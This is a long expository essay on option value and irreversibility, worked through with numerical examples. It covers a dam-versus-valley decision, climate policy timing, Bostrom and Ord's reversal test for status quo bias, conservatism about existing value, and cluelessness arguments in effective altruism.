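Suppose a government can dam an uninhabited valley now or in ten years' time. A dam built now would yield $4 million over the first ten years and $10 million after that. Botanists are testing a plant that grows only in the valley. If it yields a medicine, the undammed valley will be worth $25 million, and if it does not, the valley will be worth nothing. The two results are equally likely, and the botanists will report before the ten years are up. In millions of dollars, the choices look like this:

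| Course | If the plant is useful | If it is useless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam now | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Never dam | 25 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Wait for the report, then choose | 25 | 10 | 17.5 |

Waiting gives up a sure 4 million but still beats building the dam now by 3.5 million on average, because a government that waits builds only if the plant proves useless. This holds even if the government doesn't dislike risk, since the table compares averages.

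Waiting is better than damming now only because of the report. If the botanists never finished, the government would know no more in ten years than it does today. It would compare a dam worth 10 with a valley worth 12.5 on average, and would leave the valley alone. Waiting without learning is therefore worth 12.5, which is less than the 14 from damming now. The report raises the value of waiting from 12.5 to 17.5, and the difference of 5 is the option value.

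*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) calls the 5 the "quasi-option value", meaning the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait. Economists also use a second definition, from a 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, which measures how much the chance to postpone adds to the value of the best now-or-never choice. Here that is 17.5 − 14 = 3.5.

Traeger shows how to correct the ordinary decision rule. The net present value of the dam, or its advantage over never building, is 14 − 12.5 = 1.5. Because this is positive, the ordinary rule says to build. The corrected rule says to build now only if

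net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value

The simple option value is the value of being able to build later without having learned anything. In the valley it is zero, because a government that had learned nothing would not build later either. Since 1.5 is less than 5, the government should wait.

A positive option value does not always justify waiting. If the dam would yield 9 million in its first ten years, building now would be worth 19 million. The report would still be worth 5 million to a government that waited, but waiting would bring in only 17.5 million, so the government should build. Impatience can also justify acting now. In one of Traeger's examples, a new technology costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chance. An investor who waits to find out avoids paying for a flop and earns 1.5 on average, compared with 1 from investing at once. But the 1.5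 comes a period later, so an investor who values money then at less than two-thirds of money now should not wait.

Waiting can be the better choice even if the dam can be removed. Suppose the government could drain the reservoir and restore the valley for *c* million. It could build now, collect its 4 million, and restore the valley if the plant proved useful. On average it would get 4 + ½(25 − *c*) + ½(10), or 21.5 − *c*/2 million. This exceeds the 17.5 million from waiting only if *c* is below 8. If *c* is between 8 and 15, a government that had already built the dam would pay to restore the valley if the plant proved useful, but it would have done better to wait for the news before building. The choice therefore depends on the cost of reversal, which is one of the five points that a claim about reversibility has to specify.

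### If the chance to build may lapse

So far the government has lost nothing by waiting except ten years of income. Now suppose the river crosses a border, and the treaty that permits the dam may lapse during the wait with probability *p*. The lapse does no harm if the plant turns out to be useful, because the government would not have built anyway. If the plant is useless, the government loses the 10 million that the dam would have earned. Waiting is then worth

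½(25) + ½(1 − *p*)(10) = 17.5 − 5*p*

This exceeds 14 only if *p* is below 0.7. If the treaty has a 40 per cent chance of lapsing, waiting is worth 15.5 and is still the better choice, but at 80 per cent it is worth 13.5 and the government should build.

With the treaty in doubt, either choice could be irreversible, since building floods the valley and waiting may mean losing the chance to build the dam. The government can no longer decide just by preferring what can be undone. It has to compare how much it would lose in each case and how likely the loss is.

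### Sunk investment and lasting emissions

The debate over how soon to cut greenhouse gas emissions has the same structure. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two kinds of irreversibility that work in opposite directions. The money power companies spend on mandatory chimney scrubbers can't be recovered if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason for governments to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time and can permanently damage ecosystems, so acting early also has a lasting benefit, which Pindyck calls a "sunk benefit".

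He first works out the effect of sunk costs in a simple model. The yearly harm from a unit of pollutant, *θ*, wanders at random, so people keep learning about it but never know its future course. The policy ends all emissions for a fixed cost that nobody can recover. Without uncertainty, it would pay to adopt the policy once *θ* reached a level at which the future harm avoided equals the cost. With uncertainty, *θ* must reach that level multiplied by *γ*/(*γ* − 1). If *θ* has no upward or downward trend,

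*γ* = ½ + √(¼ + 2*r*/*σ*²)

where *r* is the interest rate and *σ* measures how much *θ* varies from year to year. With *r* at 4 per cent and *σ* at 20 per cent, *γ* is 2, so the harm must be twice as great as the ordinary rule requires before society should act. With *σ* at 10 per cent, it must be about 1.4 times as great.

This result favours delay, but it depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The multiplier would be the same whether the pollutant lasted a year or centuries. Harm in this version is proportional to the amount of pollutant, so the amount already in the air does not affect how much good a later cut would do. Pindyck then examines harm that rises faster than the amount of pollutant.

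*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) examines the tension between emitting less today, to avoid lasting damage, and spending less on control equipment that may prove unnecessary. Pindyck summarizes a 1992 model of Kolstad's in which pollution never dissipates. If cutting emissions involves no sunk cost, faster learning calls for lower initial emissions, as Arrow and Fisher would expect. If part of the cost is sunk, faster learning could call for either higher or lower initial emissions.

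Many government advisers in the 1990s seem to have missed this ambiguity. According to *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997), a number of economists had inferred from Arrow, Fisher and Henry that the prospect of better information called for larger emissions cuts now. Ulph and Ulph showed that even the simplest model of warming does not meet the known conditions for that inference. When they added learning to an existing numerical model, the best level of current cuts fell for most of the parameter values they tried.

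Comparing emissions with the valley helps explain this apparent paradox. Once the government dams the valley, it has nothing left to decide, but a country that emits this year can still cut its emissions next year. Its past emissions limit its choices only if it later wants less gas in the air than it has already put there. If it expects to learn how bad warming will be, it can plan deep cuts in case the news is bad, so it has less need to cut now as insurance.

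These arguments don't justify delay in general. Sunstein cites the American judge Richard Posner, who saw early emissions cuts as buying an option to slow warming more cheaply later. He also quotes Fisher, Arrow's co-author, who wrote that it is not clear in the abstract whether investment in control should come earlier or later. Sunstein's own view in 2008 was that waiting makes sense only if it loses very little, and that the losses from climate change were large enough to justify the sunk costs. In 2000, however, William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer had estimated that a ten-year delay would cost a "trivially small" amount. Each side could call the other's preferred policy irreversible, so their disagreement comes from the size of the losses.

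### When the effect holds

Fisher gives three conditions for attaching extra value to the reversible option: the costs and benefits are uncertain, the uncertainty is likely to shrink with time, and at least one alternative is irreversible. These are enough for cases like the valley. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) explain in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the original proofs covered all-or-nothing choices and benefits that rise linearly. It is harder to say whether the effect holds when people can choose how much to invest and benefits don't rise linearly.

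They define the effect with a comparison. Let *x̂* be the choice that leaves the most flexibility, *x*₁ the best choice for someone who expects to learn a lot, and *x*₂ the best choice for someone who expects to learn less. The irreversibility effect holds if

|*x*₁ − *x̂*| ≤ |*x*₂ − *x̂*|

so that expecting to learn more never moves the best choice further from the flexible one. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives a condition that is easier to check. The effect holds if information is worth more to someone who has kept more flexibility. The valley passes this test, because the botanists' report is worth 5 to a government that has waited and nothing to one that has already built.

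The prospect of learning can lead people to keep fewer options open. Suppose a woman will learn next year what return her savings will earn in the year after. Saving more this year gives her more choice next year, but in 1980 the economist Larry Epstein showed that the prospect of learning makes her save more only if she is willing to swap spending in one year for spending in another. If she strongly prefers steady spending, she saves less, because she knows she can divide her money better later and can afford to spend a little more today. Narain and colleagues accept this as a real exception but regard it as a special case, since standard cost-benefit analysis adds up benefits over time.

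People's attitudes matter in environmental cases too. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) studies a good whose consumption may cause future damage. According to Narain and colleagues, it finds that when risks are small, people who expect better science should consume less now if their "prudence" is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence here means roughly how much more people save when the future becomes riskier. Narain and colleagues argue that this condition is sufficient but not necessary.

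It can also be hard to say which choice is the flexible one. In another of Epstein's cases, a firm buys machines now and hires workers once it knows the price of its product. If workers can easily replace machines, a small stock of machines lets the firm produce the widest range of quantities. If they can't, a large stock does, so the flexible choice is to buy more machines. Epstein counted this case against the irreversibility effect. Narain and colleagues make it fit the rule by measuring flexibility as the range of output the firm can produce. That measure is sensible for a firm, but someone has to choose it, like the list of states in the meadow, and whether the case fits the rule depends on that choice.

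### From dams to social movements

Stefan Schubert and Ben Garfinkel brought the argument into debates about how to do good with their 2017 essay *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*. They wrote it for the effective altruism movement, which was then small and had no close ties to any political party. They point out that one can dye a white cloth black at any time, but making it white again takes much more work. Growing large, becoming political and giving up a reputation for honesty may all be similarly hard to reverse.

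They define the reversibility of a move from A to B as one divided by the direct cost of returning to A. This cost covers the work of switching back, such as demolishing buildings and replanting trees to restore a national park, but not the taxes that the displaced businesses would have paid. If nobody can go back, the cost is infinite and the reversibility is zero.

Reversibility is only one of their considerations. If a large movement would do far more good than a small one, it may be right to grow even though shrinking again would be very hard. They also say reversibility does not matter at all when we already know how good each strategy is, or when we are uncertain but have no way to learn more. The usual situation is somewhere between these, and they then favour delaying a step that is hard to reverse, or testing it on a small scale first.

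A movement that keeps its options open by waiting cannot count on keeping them for ever. If it has a recurring chance to take an irreversible step, and the probability of taking it never falls below some minimum above zero, it will almost certainly take the step eventually. With a 2 per cent chance each year, the movement has a 36 per cent chance of holding out for fifty years and less than a 2 per cent chance of holding out for two hundred.

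### Three premises behind the rule

MichaelA describes a common argument that we should hold off on an irreversible action for now if we could still take it later. Delay is worthwhile only if we learn something useful in the meantime, are still able to act on it, and want to use that ability well.

**We will learn.** The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, observes that we gain nothing by delay if we cannot resolve our ignorance. Let *q* be the probability that the botanists report in time. Waiting is then worth 12.5 + 5*q*, which exceeds 14 only if *q* is above 0.3. We may learn very little just by waiting. A pause in AI development, for example, would be informative only if people did the relevant research during it. Sometimes people learn mainly by acting. Schubert and Garfinkel note that we tend to judge a strategy better once we have started on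 it, and in such cases we learn more from a small trial than from waiting.

**We will be able to act.** This may fail because the treaty lapses or because somebody else acts first. Schubert and Garfinkel connect hard-to-reverse decisions with the "unilateralist's curse", in which one member of a group can decide for everyone, as when a single guest gives away a surprise party. Suppose ten companies each hold a licence to dam the valley, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of going ahead during the wait. The chance that at least one of them builds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, even if the government itself waits.

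**We will want to act well.** The government that reads the report may not be the one that ordered it. Suppose the later government makes the right choice with probability *s* and otherwise does the opposite, damming the valley when the plant is useful and sparing it when it is not. The wrong choices are worth 5 on average, so waiting is worth 5 + 12.5*s*, which beats acting now only if *s* is above 0.72. Eckerström Liedholm concludes that if future people have worse values than ours, we may not want them to be able to reverse what we do. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* criticizes the assumption that our descendants will be much better placed to decide than we are.

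Delay may not be worthwhile even when each premise is likely, because the doubts accumulate. Suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that the botanists report in time, a 75 per cent chance that the treaty survives, and a 75 per cent chance that the later government makes the right choice given what it knows, all independent of one another. If only one of these were in doubt, waiting would still be better than building the dam today. With all three in doubt, waiting is worth about 13.4 million, against 14 million for building today.

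## Whether preserving options favours the status quo

Waiting for the botanists' report means leaving the valley as it is. Arguments for keeping options open usually end with similar advice to change nothing yet. So people who appeal to reversibility may often just be defending the status quo.

Matthew Barnett voiced this suspicion in February 2024 in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (2020), a running thread of his short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had asked why effective altruists so rarely argue for speeding up AI. A commenter, emre kaplan, replied that the changes AI brings will very likely be irreversible and that people are still learning about AI, so taking longer before training the most powerful systems makes locking in a bad outcome less likely. Kaplan thought a 2 per cent better chance of "utopia" instead of "mediocrity" was far more important than reaching utopia ten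 years sooner.

Barnett answered that all actions are in a sense irreversible, but that large changes tend to be less reversible than small ones. He thought kaplan's argument reduced to "we should generally delay large changes to the world, to preserve option value". He said that following this advice in the past would have delayed the industrial revolution and much moral and social progress. Another commenter, Michael_PJ, doubted that anyone in the eighteenth century could have used what they learned by waiting. But he thought that if they could have, delay might have been right, because we know only in hindsight that things went well.

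Barnett is right that larger changes tend to be harder to undo, because they leave more to restore and more people come to depend on them. But a government that moves the clocks forward by an hour changes everybody's day and can move them back next year, while a collector who picks the last orchid of a species makes a tiny change that nobody can undo. Barnett's summary also omits Kaplan's point that if we would learn nothing by waiting, even a large change loses no option value.

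Kaplan's comparison doesn't depend on the present being good, either. Suppose utopia would last *N* years if it began now, and mediocrity is worth nothing. Adding two percentage points to the chance of utopia is then worth 0.02*N* years of it, and a ten-year delay loses at most ten, so delay is better if *N* is above 500. If mediocrity is half as good as utopia, *N* must be above 1,000. The calculation changes for someone who gives extra weight to people alive today. Barnett does so in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), arguing largely from faster medical progress and greater prosperity for the present population.

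Still, anyone who dislikes a change can call it irreversible, assume that waiting will be informative, and leave out the losses caused by waiting. We need a way to tell when this is happening.

### Evidence that people favour what they have

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. In one of the experiments it cites, researchers gave one group of students mugs and the other chocolate bars. Every student could then swap by raising a card, but about 90 per cent kept what they had.

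With equal groups and gifts handed out at random, about half the students should have wanted to swap, whichever gift was more popular. If 70 per cent of students prefer mugs, then 30 per cent of the mug group and 70 per cent of the chocolate group have the gift they like less, which averages 50 per cent. But Bostrom and Ord don't treat the lower rate of swapping as clear evidence of error, because the students may have become fond of their mugs, and liking a thing more once you own it need not be a mistake.

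Fondness is less likely to explain the choices of electricity customers in California. Researchers asked two groups of them, one with much more reliable service than the other, to choose among six combinations of reliability and price.

| Group | Chose the service they already had | Chose the other group's service |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable service | 60.2% | 5.7% |
| Unreliable service | 58.3% | 5.8% |

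Some of these customers may have had good reasons, such as already owning a generator because of frequent power cuts. But in another study, people who imagined investing an inheritance were much more likely to choose an investment when told that much of the money was already in it, even though switching would cost almost nothing.

Part of the cause seems to be loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. In one experiment, people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the researchers described the safer programme as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it. When they described the same programme as letting 400 die, 22 per cent did. Most changes bring both gains and losses, so people who overweight the losses will reject some changes that would be good on balance.

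Arguments for preserving options can be slanted, because "closing off options" describes an act by the options it removes and leaves out any it creates. Relative reachability has the same slant by design, since it penalises lost options and counts gains as zero.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord wanted a way to detect status quo bias in moral arguments. Their main example is a safe and affordable treatment that would raise human intelligence. Many people think its overall effects would be bad, because people might become more competitive, for example, or better at inventing weapons. Most of them would also say that lowering intelligence would be bad. So they believe that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse.

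That could be true, but it would be a striking coincidence. On a long path over hills, only a few points are summits, so someone set down at random will almost certainly be on a slope, where a step one way leads up. Similarly, if a parameter can take a wide range of values, its present value is unlikely to be one of the few local optima unless something put it there.

The reversal test is a way to check for status quo bias. If someone thinks it would be bad to change a parameter in one direction, and also bad to change it in the opposite direction, they have to explain why no change to the parameter could improve our position. If they can't, we have reason to suspect that they are biased towards the status quo.

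Some opponents of enhancement have an answer to the test. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to parents choosing their children's genes, but he seems to think that parents already have too much influence over their children, so he may pass. The US President's Council on Bioethics did worse in 2003. Its report on biotechnology raised doubts about much longer lives and considered whether we should then want shorter ones. The council said that it did not want shorter lives and that the present lifespan was not ideal either, but it did not pursue the question further.

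### Four replies to the test

Bostrom and Ord discuss four ways to explain a preference for the present value.

Evolution may have set a human trait at its best level, as it probably did for the size of the heart relative to the body. Bostrom and Ord doubt that this holds for intelligence. A sweet tooth, for instance, was useful when sugar was scarce but is harmful now. Large brains used to be a greater disadvantage, because food was short and a big head made birth more dangerous. Evolution may never have produced some useful traits, and in any case it selects for reproduction rather than for living well.

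**Transition costs.** The metric system may be better than the American one and still not be worth the cost of switching. Bostrom and Ord point out that we pay such a cost once, while the benefit can be permanent. If switching costs $100 million and saves $5 million a year forever, the savings are worth $125 million at an interest rate of 4 per cent, which is more than the cost. At 6 per cent they are worth about $83 million, which is less.

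Even if the current level of a trait such as intelligence isn't the best, changing it may risk large losses for a small gain. Bostrom and Ord accept that this can justify staying put, but only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. Uncertainty alone favours neither side, since the gains may also be larger than we expect. A tribe of Australopithecus debating whether to become as clever as modern humans could not have foreseen literature or music. Greater intelligence might also protect us against dangers such as pandemics.

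On a person-affecting view of ethics, we should benefit only people who exist already or will exist whatever we do. People who accept this view may see no reason to create cleverer people in place of others. Bostrom and Ord reply that almost everyone would object to deliberately choosing embryos with disorders that cause severe intellectual disability, and that the reason for this objection may also be a reason to choose higher intelligence. People who already exist would plainly be foolish to eat lead paint to become less intelligent, so no special theory is needed to show that they would gain from becoming a little more intelligent.

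They conclude that none of the four replies is a successful argument against enhancing intelligence. But some preferences for the status quo do pass the test. Making everybody four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit and would require new clothes, vehicles and doorways, so transition costs are a sufficient reason to leave height alone.

### The poisoned water supply

Opponents may still disagree about the size of the transition costs, and status quo bias can affect that judgement too. Bostrom and Ord therefore add a double reversal test. Suppose a poison that nobody can remove enters a city's water and will cause mild brain damage. A new gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Surely the citizens should take it.

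Years later, the poison is about to disappear by itself. If the citizens do nothing, they will become cleverer than they were before the accident. It would be absurd for them to pour poison into the water to stay as they are. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it is good for the citizens to end up cleverer, it would probably have been good to take the therapy even without the poison. They claim that this judgement already takes account of adaptation, transition costs, risk and person-affecting ethics, since the citizens would consider all of these before deciding not to add poison.

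This seems right about costs that arise when intelligence rises above its old level, such as rewriting the school curriculum, but it leaves out the cost of the therapy. Suppose the therapy costs $40,000 per person, preventing the damage is worth $60,000, and the later rise in intelligence is worth $20,000. The citizens should buy the therapy when the poison arrives and keep its benefits when the poison goes. But in a city with clean water, they would pay $40,000 for a gain worth $20,000. Bostrom and Ord avoid the problem in their example by assuming that the therapy is affordable.

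The gap is more serious when the intervention destroys something. Suppose the therapy also permanently removes people's sense of smell. Years later, the citizens would still refuse to poison their water, because the poison would not restore their sense of smell. It does not follow that people in an unpoisoned city should give up their sense of smell. The double reversal test is unreliable for acts that permanently remove options, because those options are already gone by the test's last step.

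### How much a failed test proves

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord need to modify their statement of the original reversal test, that they should be clearer about the burden of proof it imposes, and that they overlook one way of meeting that burden. Clarke also thinks the test is useful in a narrower range of circumstances than they claim.

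Failing the test is weaker evidence of bias than people sometimes suppose when they accuse an opponent of it. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, treats failure as fallible evidence of irrational bias rather than proof, and he doesn't take passing as a guarantee that someone is unbiased. Nebel also notes that thinking about alternatives takes effort, which is an everyday reason to keep things as they are. He always cycles to a given place by the same route, which may not be the shortest or the most pleasant, because working out a better one every time would be tiresome.

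Janhonen (2023), in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, goes further and suggests that the tendency to favour the status quo probably has some lasting adaptive value. That may be so, but the argument has the same weakness as the similar reply from evolutionary adaptation. An instinct that survived because it once helped people to have children can still lead them to choose a poor electricity contract.

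Bostrom and Ord also concede in a footnote that the test's result is less definite when the proposed change is very large, which matters for Barnett's suspicion. Suppose the best school day would last seven hours and the present one lasts six. A ten-hour day and a two-hour day would both be worse than the present one, so parents can reasonably reject both without believing that six hours is ideal. But if they reject both adding ten minutes and removing ten, they need to explain what is so good about six hours.

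Some changes have no opposite. For example, a society with no printing presses cannot have fewer of them. We can instead imagine that such a change has already happened and consider how someone living in the changed world would regard a return to ours.

### An island with and without a bridge

Suppose 2,000 people live on an island that they can leave only by ferry, and the government offers to build a bridge. Opponents say the islanders should wait, because they can build the bridge later but can never get the old island back. To test this argument, we first identify what opponents say the bridge would destroy, which is a village with hardly any cars, its own shops and its own dialect.

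Suppose the government had built the bridge fifty years ago, and someone proposes going back to the ferry. A woman who lives on the island would call this a loss of options. With the bridge, she can reach a hospital in twenty minutes, her son attends a college on the mainland, and she has forty possible employers instead of three.

Both sides are right, because they mean different things by "options". The opponents mean the kinds of island the community can still choose to become, while the woman means what a person living there can do on an ordinary day. Refusing the bridge keeps more choices open about the island's future but leaves residents with fewer choices in daily life. If the opponents say they are "preserving options" but count only choices about the island's future, they need a reason to ignore access to hospitals, colleges and jobs.

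However, their claim about the kinds of island still holds. The ferry island can get a bridge at any time for, say, $40 million. The bridged island could demolish its bridge for $5 million, but the shops have closed and the last speakers of the dialect have died, so no amount of money could bring back the old island. The woman on the bridged island can accept all this. If a miracle restored the island of fifty years ago, its inhabitants could still build a bridge. The ferry island's advantage does not depend on which island we live on, so it does not come from status quo bias.

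The industrial revolution is similar. People today would regard a return to 1750 as a terrible loss, with shorter lives and fewer things to do, eat and study. But people in 1750 could still have industrialised in some other way, perhaps with less coal or without child labour in the mills, an option we no longer have. Whether that option was worth much to them depends on whether they could have learned enough to use it, which was Michael_PJ's point.

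Some changes are equally hard to undo in either direction, and preserving options then gives no reason to favour the status quo. Suppose an island could switch from driving on the left to driving on the right, or back again, for $40 million each way. Neither arrangement leaves the islanders with more choices, but the cost of switching can still justify keeping the one they have. If driving on the right is worth $30 million more, the islanders should keep driving on whichever side they already use, and doing so would not be a mistake due to bias. If driving on the right is worth $60 million more, islanders who refuse to switch from the left need a reason other than the cost of switching.

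Finally, opponents of the bridge need to say what they expect to learn by waiting. An islander who wants to wait for a five-year study of how bridges affected similar islands can appeal to option value. But an islander who says every year that the bridge can wait until next year, and can't name any finding that would change his mind, has in effect decided against it. He may be right, but he should argue that the ferry is better.

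### When the status quo is moving

In the island example, nothing changes unless somebody builds something. Most places are already changing, so "keep things as they are" can mean either freezing the present state or letting the present process run. Bostrom and Ord's example of a poisoned city depends on this ambiguity. When a poison that lowers intelligence arrives, keeping intelligence at its present level requires therapy. Once people have had the therapy, their intelligence will rise when the poison leaves, so keeping it level would require more poison. Not intervening lets the process run at both stages, so intelligence falls at the first and, if people have had the therapy, rises at the second.

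Suppose a town of 10,000 people has been growing by 2 per cent a year. Its council promises to keep things as they are. This could mean any of three policies:

- holding the population at 10,000;
- adding 200 people a year, as the town did last year;
- continuing to grow by 2 per cent a year.

After 35 years, the town would have 10,000 people under the first policy, 17,000 under the second and about 20,000 under the third. Voters who all want to "keep things as they are" could therefore disagree about whether to build several thousand houses. Choosing among these policies resembles choosing between a starting-state baseline and an inaction baseline.

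People can also favour the status quo in one respect and oppose it in another. Nebel's example is New Coke, the sweeter drink that replaced Coca-Cola's original recipe in 1985. New Coke had done much better in blind taste tests, but customers were angry about losing the old formula, and the company had to bring it back. A drinker may care more about keeping the same brand than about keeping the same taste.

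A rule of preserving options often favours keeping the present state over continuing the present process. Birch trees will turn an open heath into a wood unless volunteers cut down the saplings every winter. If the heath has rare lizards that nobody could reintroduce, the rule favours this constant interference. Likewise, the argument from irreversible warming is that a country should stop burning coal at its usual rate, which would end an existing process. So Barnett's suspicion is only partly right, because keeping options open may require disrupting business as usual.

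We can also apply the reversal test to a process by treating its rate as the parameter. If a town is growing at 2 per cent, a councillor who opposes both faster and slower growth has to explain why 2 per cent is best. Someone who objects to any change in the pace of AI development has to give the same kind of explanation. The town's growth rate is mostly the result of thousands of separate decisions to move house or have a child, so it would be surprising if it were the best rate for the town. The councillor could reply that builders and schools have planned for 2 per cent. Disrupting those plans would be a transition cost, which may be a good reason to change the rate slowly.

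### Conserving what is valuable

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of retaining what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable. His argument does not depend on transition costs or learning. Cohen, a Marxist political philosopher, was not defending the existing distribution of wealth. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that reprints the essay, identifies three grounds for the bias. The first is that a thing may matter to someone because of their relationship with it, as a grandmother's ring does. The second is that it may be worth cherishing as the particular thing it is. The third is that we should accept some things as given instead of treating everything as material for us to shape.

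The bias has a limit, which Bader writes as a condition. We should replace *x* with *y* only if

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*)

where *x* and *y* stand for the value of each thing in itself and Δ(*x*) is the extra weight that *x* gets for being the particular thing that exists. Suppose the island has an old chapel worth 10, with an extra weight of 3. The islanders should keep it if they could replace it with a new chapel worth 12, but not if they could replace it with one worth 14. Cohen called conservatism an expensive taste, because conservatives give up value in order not to give up things that have value.

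Bader finds several difficulties in treating the bias as extra value. If the islanders wrongly build the chapel worth 12, its existence adds 3, for a total of 15. So they should not replace it with the chapel worth 14, even though they should have built that one. It is also unclear how to treat bad things that already exist. If existing gives a bad thing extra weight against it, the islanders should replace an eyesore worth −10 with a new one worth −12, since the old one now counts as −13. By the same reasoning, they should then replace the new one with something worth −14, and so on. Bader thinks it more promising to say that existing things have a status we should respect than to give them more value.

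Other philosophers explain the same intuitions with less theory. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that consequentialists can account for many of Cohen's cases by valuing properties such as historical significance, which a new chapel would lack. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, appeals to the pain of losing things we have become attached to, including things of fairly neutral value. On this account, the islanders have a reason to keep a plain old bench they are fond of, but presumably no such reason to keep one nobody has noticed.

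Cohen's bias can extend to the future, since he accepts that we can owe the same respect to things that will exist later. As Bader reads him, it covers things that will exist whichever option we choose. If the islanders are certain to inherit a painting next year, they should give it the same weight as one already on the wall. But acts as small as delaying a bus change who will be born, so hardly anybody living in 2300 would have existed whichever option we chose. In practice, then, the bias mainly protects what is here now.

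Cohen's argument gives the islanders a reason to protect their dialect and their chapel, but not to keep low wages or a slow ambulance, which aren't valuable things. It doesn't settle how much the dialect should count against a hospital. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a blog post on an earlier version of the paper, reports that Cohen declined to say how far we should honour the conservative truth when it conflicts with others. The argument also doesn't show that the ferry island is better than the bridged one. People on the bridged island will have built things they cherish, perhaps including the bridge, and the argument supports keeping those too.

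It also differs from the argument about options. Like the redwoods, the chapel can deserve protection even when its option value is zero. And if the islanders commit to keeping it for its own sake, they give up the option of replacing it with a slightly better one.

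## Reversibility as a guide when long-run effects are unknown

The islanders arguing about the bridge can at least list what is at stake, such as a dialect, a hospital and some jobs on the mainland. Impartial altruists have a harder task, because they want to do the most good for everybody and give a stranger in the year 5000 the same weight as a neighbour, so they have to allow for effects that nobody has thought of yet. Reversibility can look like a way out. If they cannot tell which act is best, perhaps they can at least choose one that can be undone.

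### The argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni set out a severe version of this problem in a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025. He restated it in June 2026 in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments*. He calls the problem unawareness. Some possible outcomes have never occurred to us, and those that have, such as "humanity settles other galaxies", are too vague for us to say how good they would be. His argument concerns preferences that rest on an impartial comparison of consequences, and it has three premises:

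1. To justify preferring A to B in this way, it isn't enough that A seems good by some rule of thumb. We must in some sense "expect" that an idealized version of ourselves, able to add up every possible consequence, would give A the higher expected value.
2. If we understand the consequences coarsely enough, we have no argument for expecting A's idealized value to be higher than B's, lower or equal. The two acts are then incomparable.
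3. We do understand the total consequences of any two acts that coarsely.

It follows that nobody can justify preferring any act to any other on impartial grounds.

A donor is deciding whether to pay for malaria nets. The nets will save children, many of whom will grow up to eat meat, so farms will keep more animals. A larger population may also bring dangerous technology sooner. Commenters raised both worries about this kind of charity in *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, an August 2026 discussion thread on the Forum. Suppose that on some defensible ways of filling in the details, paying for the nets does 1,000 units more good than keeping the money, and on others it does 900 units more harm. In DiGiovanni's view, she may prefer the nets only if paying for them is better than keeping the money on every defensible way.

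The bus driver avoided this problem because his two hypotheses were symmetrical and cancelled out. DiGiovanni denies that unknown effects cancel in the same way. Learning about the farm animals should also change what the donor expects of the considerations she hasn't yet heard about, and there is no reason for her new expectations to balance exactly. She also can't rely on a hunch that nets are good, because the hunch is more evidence that she doesn't know how to weigh.

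He doesn't conclude that nothing matters, since the donor can still refuse to lie and act out of compassion. He also thinks people can often trust their judgement on smaller questions, where they understand how things work and have a record of being right. Impartial altruists have neither advantage, and they have repeatedly discovered considerations that made a project that looked good seem bad.

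Richard Yetter Chappell (2026), in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, compares the argument for cluelessness to radical scepticism, noting that we would have almost no beliefs left if we gave up every conclusion we couldn't prove to a sceptic's satisfaction. Jim Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, finds it unclear at what point an understanding becomes too coarse to trust. DiGiovanni draws the line where a comparison starts to depend on arbitrary choices about the missing details, but people can still disagree about which choices are arbitrary. The third premise is the easiest to challenge because it covers every pair of acts. But a weaker premise, covering only most of the acts altruists choose between, would still leave the donor in difficulty.

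### The cost of putting things back

Toby Tremlett and Will Aldred (2026), in *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, invited responses to DiGiovanni and offered up to $50,000 for an original solution or a decisive critique. One entrant accepted DiGiovanni's conclusion for the sake of argument and proposed reversibility as the remedy. The organisers rejected the essay because it did not engage closely with his argument, but the entrant posted it on the Forum. The essay is still the most direct attempt to get guidance from reversibility when other guidance has failed.

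The essayist concedes that nobody can undo all of an act's consequences, but people who want to reverse something rarely think about all of them. Someone who has broken a glass wants a whole glass on the table and no pieces on the floor, and doesn't list the drinks she can no longer pour. The essayist therefore defines partial reversibility as the cost of restoring the things involved in an act to something near their original circumstances. (Strictly, this measures irreversibility.) One advantage of this definition is that people can investigate such costs, for example by trying different ways of demolishing a statue, without having to predict the next thousand years.

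The things involved in an act make up its "scope", but the effects of some acts spread beyond it. In the essay's example, Jane falsely tells Jesse that Jack is about to quit his job, and Jesse tells five other people. Jane's act involved one conversation, but undoing it may take six, unless Jesse passes on the correction as eagerly as he did the rumour. If each of the five has told five more, she has 31 people to talk to.

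To choose between acts, the essayist suggests the score

EV(*α*) − *λR*(*α*)

where EV is the expected value of act *α*, *R* is the cost of reversing it, and *λ* sets how much that cost matters. Suppose a vaccine stockpile has an expected value of 40 and would cost 5 to undo, while a research programme has an expected value of 60 and would cost 100 to undo. With *λ* at 0.1, the research wins by 50 to 39.5. With *λ* at 0.5, the stockpile wins by 37.5 to 10. The essay gives no way to set *λ*. It does limit the score's job, which is to help at the margin between acts that already seem good.

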